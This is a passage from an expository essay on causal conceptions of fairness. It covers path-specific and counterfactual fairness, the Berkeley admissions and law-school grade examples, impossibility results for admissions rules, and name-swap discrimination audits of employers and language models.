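Path-specific fairness is a way of stating either view exactly. Let S be the protected attribute, Y the decision and Π the set of forbidden paths from S to Y. Write Y(Π, s′) for the decision a person would have received if S had taken the value s′ along the paths in Π and kept its real value along every other path. In the definition used in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), a decision rule is fair with respect to Π if, for every value s′,

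E[Y(Π, s′) | W] = E[Y | W],

where W is whatever information about people the comparison holds fixed. In words, changing the attribute along the forbidden paths alone makes no difference to the average decision for people who are alike in W.

If a woman applied to F and Π contains only the direct path, we keep her application at F and ask whether F would have treated her differently as a man. If Π also contains the path through department, we first ask where she would have applied as a man. That might have been A, where her odds of admission would have been much better. If Π contains every path and W contains everything known about the applicant, the requirement becomes counterfactual fairness. For the Berkeley women as a group, assuming no hidden causes, there is practically no disadvantage through the direct path alone, but a 14-point disadvantage when the path through department is included.

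### Four ways to mark a path

Researchers have proposed several ways of recording which paths a rule permits. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) do this by labelling variables. They call a mediator a "resolving variable" if the attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory, and they give department choice as an example. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if some path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They describe this as the sceptic's viewpoint, since it treats every path as unacceptable by default. From the "benevolent" viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable labelled a proxy. If referees wrote weaker letters for women, and nobody had labelled the letters, their influence on admissions would be objectionable from the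 sceptic's viewpoint but not from the benevolent one.

Labelling a variable as resolving is quicker than judging every path, but cruder. Once department is labelled this way, every path through it counts as acceptable, including one that began with a hostile department chair. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that a fuller treatment would examine each path, but call doing so "tedious in practice".

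Nabi and Shpitser instead list the disallowed paths. They then fit a predictive model that stays as close as possible to the data while keeping the effect along those paths within set limits, usually at or near zero. In their version, a prediction for a new person averages over the mediators whose models the procedure has altered, so it can ignore some information specific to that person.

Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards useful information, so they correct the mediators instead. Suppose referees undervalue women's laboratory work, so that women average 68 on a reference score and equally good men average 72. A woman with 71 is 3 points above the average for women. The correction adds those 3 points to the men's average of 72, giving her 75, and does not change her choice of department. This is the three-step calculation used for Dana, applied only to the paths that someone has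 called unfair.

The fourth approach borrows from American employment law, under which an employer may defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it is job-related and consistent with "business necessity". Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use Berkeley to introduce the idea. A university may not look at gender directly, but society might accept its use of department. Their later paper, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, points out that earlier methods required forbidden paths to carry no effect but set no limit on permitted ones. The paper requires a permitted path to carry exactly the effect it has on the real outcome. If department choice accounts for a 5-point difference between men and women in finishing a degree, a prediction of who will finish should reproduce exactly those 5 points.

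A yes-or-no decision can still enlarge an accurately predicted difference between groups. Suppose a college predicts that every man has a 51% chance of finishing and every woman a 49% chance, and admits anyone above 50%. It admits every man and no women, so a 2-point difference in predicted chances becomes a 100-point difference in admission rates. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes weak business necessity, which permits the difference in the prediction but not the increase caused by the cut-off, from strong business necessity, which permits both.

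| Approach | What someone must supply | What the method does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Labels for resolving variables or proxies | Looks for effects that the labels do not excuse, and removes them |
| Nabi and Shpitser | A list of disallowed paths and a limit | Refits the model so that their effect stays within the limit |
| Chiappa and Gillam | A list of unfair paths | Corrects the mediators on those paths |
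| Plečko and Bareinboim | The set of paths covered by business necessity | Checks that each path carries the effect it should |

The two readings of Berkeley disagree about the middle column, and no method determines its entries. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". Plečko and Bareinboim write that societal consensus and legal requirements usually settle the choice. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), calls the labelling a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

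Recent audits of AI systems work the same way. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used 60,800 artificial résumés, built from American population statistics, to test eight models that score job applications. They classed education and work experience as permitted, on grounds of business necessity, and names and addresses as forbidden. They say the variables could be sorted in other ways.

### Whether control can supply the list

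An obvious candidate for the missing rule is to permit a path if the person controlled the mediator on it, and forbid it otherwise. At Berkeley, the result would depend on what "control" means. Women chose which departments to apply to, but by then many lacked the first degree they would have needed to switch to a very different field. And a university that told a historian to become an engineer to improve her chances would be asking her to give up something that might matter to her as much as a religion. So the rule would permit the path if "uncontrollable" means unchosen, but would probably forbid it for many applicants if it means unchangeable or too important to be asked to change.

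The rule still fails if we choose one meaning and keep to it. Nabi and Shpitser imagine an agency that gives a strength test to applicants for construction jobs. Sex affects strength, and although people can train, they do not choose the part of the difference that comes from their sex, so the rule would forbid that part of the path. Nabi and Shpitser think the agency may reasonably require strength because construction work requires it, but that a fitness test would be inappropriate for accountants. An applicant has the same control over her strength in both cases, so control cannot explain why the path is acceptable in only one.

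The same example includes a mediator that people often control, the number of children they have. The agency might prefer applicants with fewer, but Nabi and Shpitser say that women should not suffer in their careers for bearing children. A defender of the rule could answer that parenthood is too important for an employer to ask anyone to forgo it. That seems right, but it changes the meaning of control partway through the argument, and a historian's vocation might then deserve the same protection. The sorting in *PopResume* also fits the rule poorly. It treats address as forbidden and education as permitted, even though adults have more say over which state they live in than over the schools they attended as children.

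Relevance to the task handles the strength test better, but a relevant mediator can still be unfair to use. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers a trial system that uses income to help decide cases. If discriminatory hiring produced the differences in income, the path from race to income is objectionable, and so is any decision that relies on it, even if income predicts guilt quite well. The paper also considers whether trial decisions based on income would be fair if the hiring had been fair. It is hard to think so, which suggests that a mediator may be wrong to use even when it came about fairly.

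A more promising approach is to ask whether the decision needs the mediator, and whether anyone wronged the person in producing it. The committee in F needed to know who had applied to F. If a school or a department had pushed women out of other fields, those women had a complaint against it, and also against the university if the department was one of its own. We could then accept what Bickel and his co-authors said about the committees without accepting that the 14-point gap was fair.

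### Which departments to expand

Applicants controlled, at most, the first half of the path, from sex to department. The second half, from department to admission, depended on how many places each department had, and the university had some control over that. It could have created more places in the fields where women were applying.

If Berkeley had moved 100 places from A to F, and each department had kept the same ratio of men to women among those it admitted, A would have gone from 601 places to 501 and F from 46 to 146. With the applicants of 1973, the admission rate across the six departments would have fallen to about 43% for men and risen to about 32% for women. This would have cut the gap from 14 points to 11 without any woman choosing a different department. Moving the places would have been difficult, since they depend on teaching staff, research money and the jobs available to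 graduates, and more people might have applied to F once it became easier to enter.

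## Predicting law school grades with every effect of race and sex removed

The two readings of Berkeley differ over which routes from sex to admission a university may allow. A university can avoid that argument by allowing none. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed this approach and tried it on the grades of American law students. Of the methods discussed so far, this one relies most on the idea that people should not have to answer for what they do not control.

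### The formula

A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the protected attribute could take. Here A is the attribute, such as race, and a is the person's actual race. X stands for everything else in the file, such as test scores, and x for this person's own entries. U is the person's unobserved background, meaning whatever shapes the file without being caused by anything in it. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and let the consequences follow. The left side describes the prediction the person gets, and the right side the one she would have got. Her real race and real scores appear after the bar on both sides because they are the evidence about U.

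The calculation follows the three steps used for Dana: *abduction* (inferring U from the file), *action* (changing the person's race) and *prediction* (recomputing whatever depends on race). The file rarely determines U exactly, so abduction usually gives a range of values with a probability for each. To build a fair predictor, Kusner and colleagues draw many plausible values of U for each past student and train the predictor on those values instead of the raw scores. For a new applicant, they average the predictor's outputs over the plausible values of her U.

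The predictor may need a person's race as an input to remove the effects of race. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a place where aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. An insurer that uses both race and colour can account for their preference for red and charge only for aggression.

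The formula applies to each person because an average can hide unfairness. If an employer marked half its female applicants down and the other half up by the same amount, sex would have no average effect on their marks, but every woman would have been treated differently because of her sex.

### Knowledge, test scores and first-year grades

The experiment used a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, score on the LSAT (the entrance exam), grade average before law school, and grade average in the first year of law school. The task was to predict the first-year average. In the assumed graph, race and sex affect the LSAT score and both grade averages.

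Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each resting on stronger assumptions than the one before. The first uses only recorded facts that the protected attributes do not affect, but the law school data contained none. The second assumes that an unobserved quantity, which they call knowledge, affects all three results and is not affected by race or sex. Their model "Fair K" estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that estimate. The third assumes that each result is the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and a personal remainder. Their model "Fair Add" subtracts the two effects and predicts from the remainder.

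| Model | Information used to predict the grade | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, earlier grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Personal remainders of LSAT and earlier grades | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were only 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. It is hard to tell how much useful information the fair models kept, because the comparison leaves out a model that predicts the average grade for everyone. Silva, one of the original paper's four authors, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that these data contain a lot of noise.

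Kusner and colleagues also simulated how the other two models' predictions would change if students had been of another race or sex. Changing race altered the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, those of the model that was not given race. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had barely affected the scores. The simulation assumed that the graph with knowledge in it was right, so it could not test whether it was.

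### A 34 that beats a 38

Fair Add can reverse the order of two students. Maya scores 34 on a test, in a group that averages 30. Leo scores 38, in a group that averages 36. Fair Add subtracts each group's average from its members' scores, which leaves Maya with +4 and Leo with +2, so it ranks Maya first. The method implies that Maya would have scored 40 in Leo's group, two points more than he did.

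This assumes that the whole 6-point difference between the averages is an effect of group membership. If 4 of the points came through a back-door path, from family incomes that differ for historical reasons, Maya would have scored only 36 in Leo's group and he would stay ahead. It also assumes that belonging to the other group would have changed everyone's score by the same amount. If Maya had gone to an excellent school that few others in her group could attend, being in Leo's group might have raised her score by much less than 6 points.

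Using the remainder to measure merit also assumes that Maya deserves credit for her +4. The +4 might come from hard work, but it could also come from talent, luck on the day or rich parents.

Roemer's method can give a different result from Fair Add because he compares people's ranks within their groups. Suppose scores in Maya's group have a standard deviation of 8, and those in Leo's group a standard deviation of 2. Maya is then half a standard deviation above her group's average, and Leo is one above his. If the two distributions have the same shape, Leo has the higher rank.

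### Whether a skill counts however someone acquired it

The case for subtracting the effects of race is moral. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a borrower who defaults because prejudiced employers would not hire him, and they blame a world that punishes people for something "out of their control". The argument is that nobody chooses their race or sex, and nobody should lose out because of something they did not choose. If race lowered an applicant's score, a school that uses the score makes her lose out because of her race. So, on this argument, nothing that race or sex causes may count.

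Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) state the other half of this view in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They write that protected attributes carry information about things outside a person's control, while the unobserved background carries information about things within it, which a decision may fairly use. The second claim does not follow from the definition. If race does not cause U in a graph, that does not mean the person chose U. Maya did not choose her talent or her parents' money, and Fair Add would credit her with both. A defender could answer that the rule is meant to deal only with race and sex, but then lack of control cannot be the whole reason for it.

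The opposing view is that a real skill counts however someone acquired it. If Leo reads legal arguments better than Maya because he went to better schools, he will follow more of the first week's cases, and a client would later have reason to prefer him. Maya may have a strong complaint against whoever ran her schools, but on this view that does not make it unfair for a law school to consider Leo's better reading. Someone who holds this view could still use path-specific fairness, an option that Kusner and colleagues mention, and permit effects that pass through reading skill.

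Both sides should accept the subtraction if the test is biased. Suppose the two groups read equally well, but the wording of the questions lowers scores in Maya's group by 6 points. Subtracting the group averages then gives a better estimate of what each student can do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, describe a college in this position, where a grade equals ability plus a bias that depends on group. Because the college cares only about ability, it should take group into account when it interprets the grade. The arithmetic is the same whether the test is biased or the schools were unequal, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

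Silva raises a different worry, that fair predictions could harm the applicants themselves. A business owner who faces prejudice in the community is more likely to default on a loan, and a prediction that ignores the prejudice does not remove that risk. A student admitted on a fair prediction may likewise struggle, and lose time and money. Silva suggests that institutions should share more of the loss when someone fails, for example through public funds that cover part of a loan, or an easy transfer to another course. These measures would answer much of the objection, but a law school that controls only its own admissions could not provide them alone.

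### What the requirement costs in accuracy

Maya and Leo's example also shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose first-year marks exactly equal test scores and the two groups are the same size. A fair predictor adds each student's remainder to the overall average of 33, so it predicts 37 for Maya and 35 for Leo. Each prediction is off by 3 points. If the group averages had been 32 and 34, every prediction would have been off by only 1 point. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves more generally that the unavoidable loss depends mainly on how strongly the outcome is related to the protected attribute.

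In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) divide the loss of accuracy among the causal paths that a rule blocks, and conclude from several real datasets that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Their method can make the loss larger than necessary. In their worked example, the fully fair predictor ignores the mediator entirely, whereas Fair Add would keep the differences between people in the mediator that have nothing to do with the attribute.

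Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had biased the first-year grades. If so, part of the fair models' larger error came from not reproducing that bias. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, tested the idea on income data with an artificial protected attribute added. They corrupted the recorded outcomes of one group and trained several predictors on the corrupted records. The counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against those records (77.0% versus 82.8%), but more accurate when measured against the correct ones (82.0% versus 80.3%).

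Their theory covers cases in which the attribute has no real effect on the outcome but the data make it look as if it does, so it would apply to biased marking. If unequal schooling has left Maya's group with weaker reading skills, however, the fair prediction really is less accurate, and only a moral argument can justify it.

### Equal selection rates

A much simpler rule, demographic parity, would require a college to admit the same share of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that counterfactual fairness is basically the same rule. If they are right, the causal graphs and unobserved backgrounds would be unnecessary.

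In simple graphs, counterfactual fairness leads to equal rates across groups. If each person's prediction would be the same in any group, and unobserved backgrounds have the same distribution in every group, then so do the predictions. Bhadane and colleagues prove this for Berkeley admissions, assuming that no hidden variable affects both sex and the other variables. The six largest departments together admitted men at a higher rate than women, so under that assumption their admissions were not counterfactually fair.

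The result fails if the attribute shares a cause with something else the college uses. At Dana's college, counterfactual fairness would remove the 6 points of the admissions gap that were an effect of race and leave the 10 that came from a shared history. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd should usually also protect the attribute's causes. If the college protected that history too, it would have to remove all 16 points. Silva stresses that the definition does not require this and that people choose which attributes to protect.

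Equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness either. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that they nearly do, because we can take any predictor with equal rates and call its output the unobserved background. The output is then unrelated to race, as the definition requires. Silva replies that calling a number the background does not make it a cause of anything. Suppose a college admits the top half of each group, and Maya is in the top half of hers. If she would also have been in the top half of Leo's group, the decision about her passes the test. But in his group she might have gone to schools that suited her less well than they suited her classmates, and ended up in the bottom half. The decision would then fail. Nobody can observe her in both groups, so we cannot tell from admission rates whether the decision was counterfactually fair.

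Rosenblatt and Witter object on more practical grounds. They think that if one Black student is ahead of another in the original predictions, a fair method should keep her ahead, because people will not trust a method that reorders them for no visible reason. The 2017 methods did reorder students within groups in the law school data, while two simple rescaling methods preserved the order and were more accurate. Silva answers that the data are so noisy that even ranking students by their actual grades gives a very different order from the original predictions. That weakens the case for treating the original order as correct, but an applicant who fell behind someone with a lower original prediction might still want an explanation.

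### When fairness requires a lottery

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel imagine a college that applies such definitions when choosing among 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, and about a third of them belong to a group with fewer opportunities. These opportunities affect both how well prepared applicants are and how they score on a test. Preparation also affects the score and raises the chance of graduating. The college sees only race and score.

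Nilforoshan and colleagues judge an admissions rule by how many students graduate and how many it admits from the disadvantaged group. People may disagree about how much diversity matters, as long as they do not count it as a drawback. The main theorem is that, for almost every possible population, any counterfactually fair rule is one that all these people would reject in favor of some other rule the college could have used. The same holds for path-specific fairness in general. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a population picked at random has zero probability of being one.

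The proof starts with two applicants from the same group. If a college admits the one less likely to graduate and rejects the other, it could swap them and expect more graduates with no loss of diversity. A rule that no such swap can improve must therefore have a cut-off for each group and admit everyone above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college has only one free choice. But counterfactual fairness sets a separate condition for applicants with each combination of race and score. One choice can satisfy all of those conditions only by coincidence, and they would no longer all hold if a few applicants moved across a cut-off.

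In the example, the only counterfactually fair rule is to admit every applicant with the same probability. Suppose the college instead admits 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers, whatever their race. A Black applicant with a low score might have had a 40% chance of a high score had she been white. Her chance of admission would then have been 42% (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10%) instead of 10%, so the rule is unfair to her. Raising the chance for Black low scorers to 42% would still leave the rule unfair by this definition, because a white high scorer might have scored low had he been Black, and his chance of admission would then have averaged less than 90%.

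This ends only if every applicant has the same chance of admission. For the applicants with the highest chance, that chance must equal the average of the chances they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the highest value only if every number in it does. If these applicants could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must also have the highest chance. By the same reasoning, so must everyone in their own group. A college with room for half its applicants would have to draw lots. If the file also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, the college could select by age but still not by score.

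### Which premises a defender can reject

The argument for a lottery works only if the effect of race on scores varies unpredictably from person to person. If race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, as Fair Add assumes, different cut-offs for each group can be fair. With a 6-point shift, a college could require 33 from Maya's group and 39 from Leo's, and so admit Maya and reject Leo. The main theorem does not cover this case either, because it assumes that a person's score in one group does not fix her score in the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues think a uniform shift would be rare in practice, and they are probably right, since schools and families affect children in such different ways.

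Fair K is more vulnerable because a college has to estimate knowledge from scores that also depend on chance. The same applicant might have had better or worse luck in the other group, and so received a different estimate. If the college could observe knowledge directly, it could rank applicants by it, because race does not affect knowledge in that graph.

A defender can also reject the way Nilforoshan and colleagues judge the rules. A court that excludes an illegal confession may convict fewer guilty people, but most of us would not call the exclusion a mistake for that reason alone. Someone might likewise accept that fewer students will graduate in order to treat each applicant fairly. This reply is less convincing for a constraint that makes the college admit applicants by coin toss, because it is hard to see what a well-prepared applicant from the disadvantaged group gains by losing her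 good chance of admission.

Silva replies that the definition was meant for predictions, and that a college makes its decisions afterwards. The college could predict grades fairly, then rank applicants by the predictions and reserve some places for students from particular backgrounds. Silva writes that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness alone to solve problems of allocation has misunderstood it, but admits that the original paper used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably in places. Limiting the definition to predictions leaves open how a college should use them.

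*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) instead judges a college's rule by comparing the share of each group that would graduate under it with the share that would graduate if the college did not exist. Many different rules that nobody could improve on count as perfectly fair by this measure. But it concerns what the college does for each group, so a college could do well on it while race still influenced its decisions.

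Jørgensen and colleagues instead build fairness into the college's goal. They simulate 100,000 applicants to a college that admits half of them. Among applicants with the same test score, those from the minority are less likely to graduate, so a college that wants graduates and sees only race and test scores has a reason to require higher scores from the minority. They change the goal just enough to remove that reason, by counting each majority student admitted as worth 0.07 of a graduate less. They then let the college also use a score for applicants' résumés, and they compare the two goals.

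| | Original goal | Adjusted goal |
|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students graduating | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The adjustment results in 97 fewer graduates overall but 394 more from the minority. Nilforoshan and colleagues had also recommended building a preference for diversity into the goal, but left the college to choose its strength. Jørgensen and colleagues derive the strength from the principle that a college that knows an applicant's test score should gain nothing from also knowing her race. The result depends on using the test score in this principle. They also consider using graduation itself, in which case the original goal needs no adjustment. Someone therefore still has to decide which facts about an applicant may count, as with the permitted paths at Berkeley.

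### Decisions made in sequence

All these examples involve a single prediction or decision, but schools often make a series of them, and each can affect the next. A law school might decide every week whom to offer extra tutoring, based on marks so far. A student who isn't offered tutoring in the first week may do worse in the second, and software that learns from the marks may then treat her as less likely to benefit from it.

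*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) extends the definition to such cases. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own decisions. The calculation applies the same three steps to a person's whole history. For the tutoring decision in week three, the school would infer what is particular to the student from all her marks so far, change her race, and recompute the marks week by week while keeping the tutoring she actually received. The rule is fair if it would then be just as likely to offer her tutoring. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops further methods for enforcing this.

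Keeping the earlier decisions fixed does no harm if the rule was fair from the start, because those decisions would have been the same anyway. It matters more if a school adopts the rule halfway through the year. If the school refused a student tutoring in week one because of her race, the recomputed history contains the same refusal. A decision in week three could then pass the test even though it relied on marks that the refusal had lowered.

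## Swapping names on job applications and what it means to change race

Counterfactual fairness depends on what an applicant's whole file would have contained if she had been of another race, which nobody can observe. Economists use a simpler test, in which they send employers the same invented application under different names and count the replies. These experiments are some of the best evidence that employers treat people differently because of race. But only the name changes, and scholars disagree about whether that counts as changing the applicant's race, and about whether anything could count as changing it.

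### Two experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 made-up résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records, because many people did not identify them as Black names.

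Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white name raised the callback rate by the same amount as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, and the latter increase could easily be due to chance. They suggest that employers with a pile of applications may stop reading when they see a Black name.

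Because the researchers assigned names to résumés at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. But the experiment measured only invitations to interview, and some employers may not have noticed the names. The result also may not apply to the many Black Americans whose names do not reveal their race.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large companies. They aimed to send eight applications to each of 125 entry-level jobs per company, with each job in a different county. A Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% to 23%.

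Kline and colleagues sent each company enough applications to compare companies as well. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of them. Companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but some favoured men and others favoured women, so the average hid discrimination in both directions. Pooling departments at Berkeley can hide discrimination in the same way.

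### Whether the names signal class

The names Lakisha and Emily can suggest social class as well as race. Among girls in the birth records with the names used in the Boston and Chicago experiment, 92% of the white girls and 61% of the Black girls had a mother who had finished high school. An employer who cared only about social class might therefore prefer Emily.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class explained the gap by comparing names within each race. If it did, Black applicants whose names suggested better-educated mothers should have had more callbacks. But Aisha got callbacks 2.2% of the time and Latonya 9.1%, although 77% of Aishas had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 31% of Latonyas. Among Black women, Black men, white women and white men alike, names that suggested better-educated mothers tended to get fewer callbacks, though the relationship was weak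 enough to be due to chance in all four groups. The researchers also assigned addresses at random. A better neighbourhood helped applicants with Black names no more than those with white names, which is odd if a Black name mainly suggested poverty. Kline and colleagues, who sent far more applications, could not detect any difference in callbacks between first names of the same race and sex.

This evidence counts against the idea that employers were responding to fine differences in class between names. Employers could still have assumed that everyone with a Black-sounding name grew up poor, but they would then be using race to guess at class, and so treating two people with the same résumé differently because of their apparent race. Kline and colleagues think courts would probably regard a defence based on each group's average productivity as a pretext.

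### Language models as the employer

Researchers now run the same test on language models that can screen applications. They can test tens of thousands of pairs of applications without waiting for employers to call back. The results conflict, even about which race the models favour.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, and asked for a yes or no on each candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, about as much as the large American companies did. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. The researchers suspect that the training meant to make models behave acceptably overcorrected at first and then improved. They may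 be right, but the comparison includes only one model from the earlier generation.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, which rated applications, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any name did, or more. These figures are averages over the five models, so they could hide a gap in one of them. Qwen3.5, for example, favoured Black names by about a point in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

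Models can also recognise the test. An employer in 2001 had little reason to suspect that economists had made up Lakisha Washington. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names suggesting different races, the models ranked them all equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference, but they do mean that this version of the test reveals very little. Varying the quality of the applications disguised the test much better.

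The wording of the job advertisement can also matter. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark for résumé scoring, reports that racial and gender differences persist but does not establish what triggers them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models anyone can download, non-white candidates did better than white ones when the advertisement used inclusive language and worse when it used the language of "cultural fit".

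*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) signals race through awards and roles in organisations as well as names. Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided affiliations with minority groups because these might convey more than race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. A result from names therefore cannot be assumed to hold for dialect or club membership, even though these can also signal race.

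### What the swap holds fixed

Changing the name on an application changes what an employer believes about the applicant's race when reading it, but leaves the applicant's schools, grades and past jobs the same. The test therefore measures a direct effect of race and excludes the effect that race had on the résumé itself. At Dana's college, a name swap would have shown no effect, because the whole gap in admissions came through test scores.

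Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, say that anyone running such a test has to specify when and how someone perceives the trait. If the test starts when an employer opens the résumé, everything on it is already fixed. If it starts when the applicant enters college, her degree might have been different. On how the trait is perceived, they note that Bertrand and Mullainathan would have got a different result if they had changed the postcode instead of the name.

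Starting late has the advantage that the test concerns one decision-maker, as a lawsuit usually does. In a 2019 essay in the online publication Phenomenal World, the philosopher Lily Hu discusses a court ruling that Judea Pearl quotes in support of the causal view. According to the ruling, the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Rahmattalabi and Xiang add that American law generally doesn't hold employers liable for relying on educational achievements that the business really needs, even if earlier discrimination affected those achievements. A name swap therefore fits the ruling's question well.

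### Whether race can be a cause

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation". When we say that coaching caused a student to do well in an exam, we compare her result with the one she would have got without the coaching, which someone could have withheld. Holland thought that if we say she did well because she is a woman, we are describing an association between an attribute and a result, because nobody could have given her the other sex as a treatment.

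James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers can manipulate *perceived* race. An employer can be shown the name "Greg" instead of "Jamal" without anyone having to imagine Jamal being born to other parents. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that a rejected applicant usually wants to know whether she would have got the job if the employer had perceived her race differently. She isn't asking whether she would have got it after living her whole life as a person of another race, in which she might never have applied.

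However, he doubts that perceived race can simply replace race in a causal graph. In the usual graph for hiring, race affects the decision both directly and through qualifications, but an employer's perception of an applicant's race cannot explain qualifications the applicant already had. Greiner and Rubin also tie the effect to the moment when a particular decision-maker first perceives someone's race. Yet we can recognise discrimination in callbacks without knowing how many people were on the hiring committee or when each saw the name.

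Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Some of these can be changed even if the whole bundle cannot, so researchers can study them one at a time. This view would explain why different signals of race have different effects on a language model. But Weinberger objects that it does not explain why a name swap tests for *racial* discrimination. Changing Greg to Geoffrey also changes the name, and nobody would do that to learn about race. Swapping Jamal for Greg is informative because each name gives the employer evidence about the applicant's race, so Weinberger thinks the name is more a proxy for race than a part of it.

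### Traits that are partly made of their supposed effects

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann has an objection that would remain even if researchers could change anything they liked. A causal graph treats race as one variable that affects others, such as schooling, income and neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu argue that a person's place in such social arrangements is part of what race *is*, rather than a result of it. This is often called the constitutive critique.

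Being a parent consists of having a child, so it does not cause someone to have one. An arrow from "parent" to "has a child" in a causal graph would be a mistake, and it would make no sense to ask how an employer would treat a woman who stopped being a parent but still had her child. Yet the causal test for race seems to require this kind of separation. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) says we have to consider how a person would have been treated had "their race and only their race" been different.

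The critique would affect the Berkeley graph too. Suppose that part of being a woman in 1973 was having schools and families steer you away from engineering. Then the arrow from sex to department would not connect two separate things. We could still change the sex on an application form, but it would be much less clear what it means to change a woman's sex and leave all her earlier choices alone.

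The claim that two résumés are identical also depends on what it means to change race. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average, and asks which white student an employer should compare him with.

| Possible counterpart to Jamal | School | Grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Greg, with only the name changed | Same as Jamal's | 3.7 |
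| Greg, allowing for the racial gap in grades at Jamal's school | Same as Jamal's | 3.9 |
| Greg, allowing for the national racial gap in grades | A mostly white school nearby | 3.82 |

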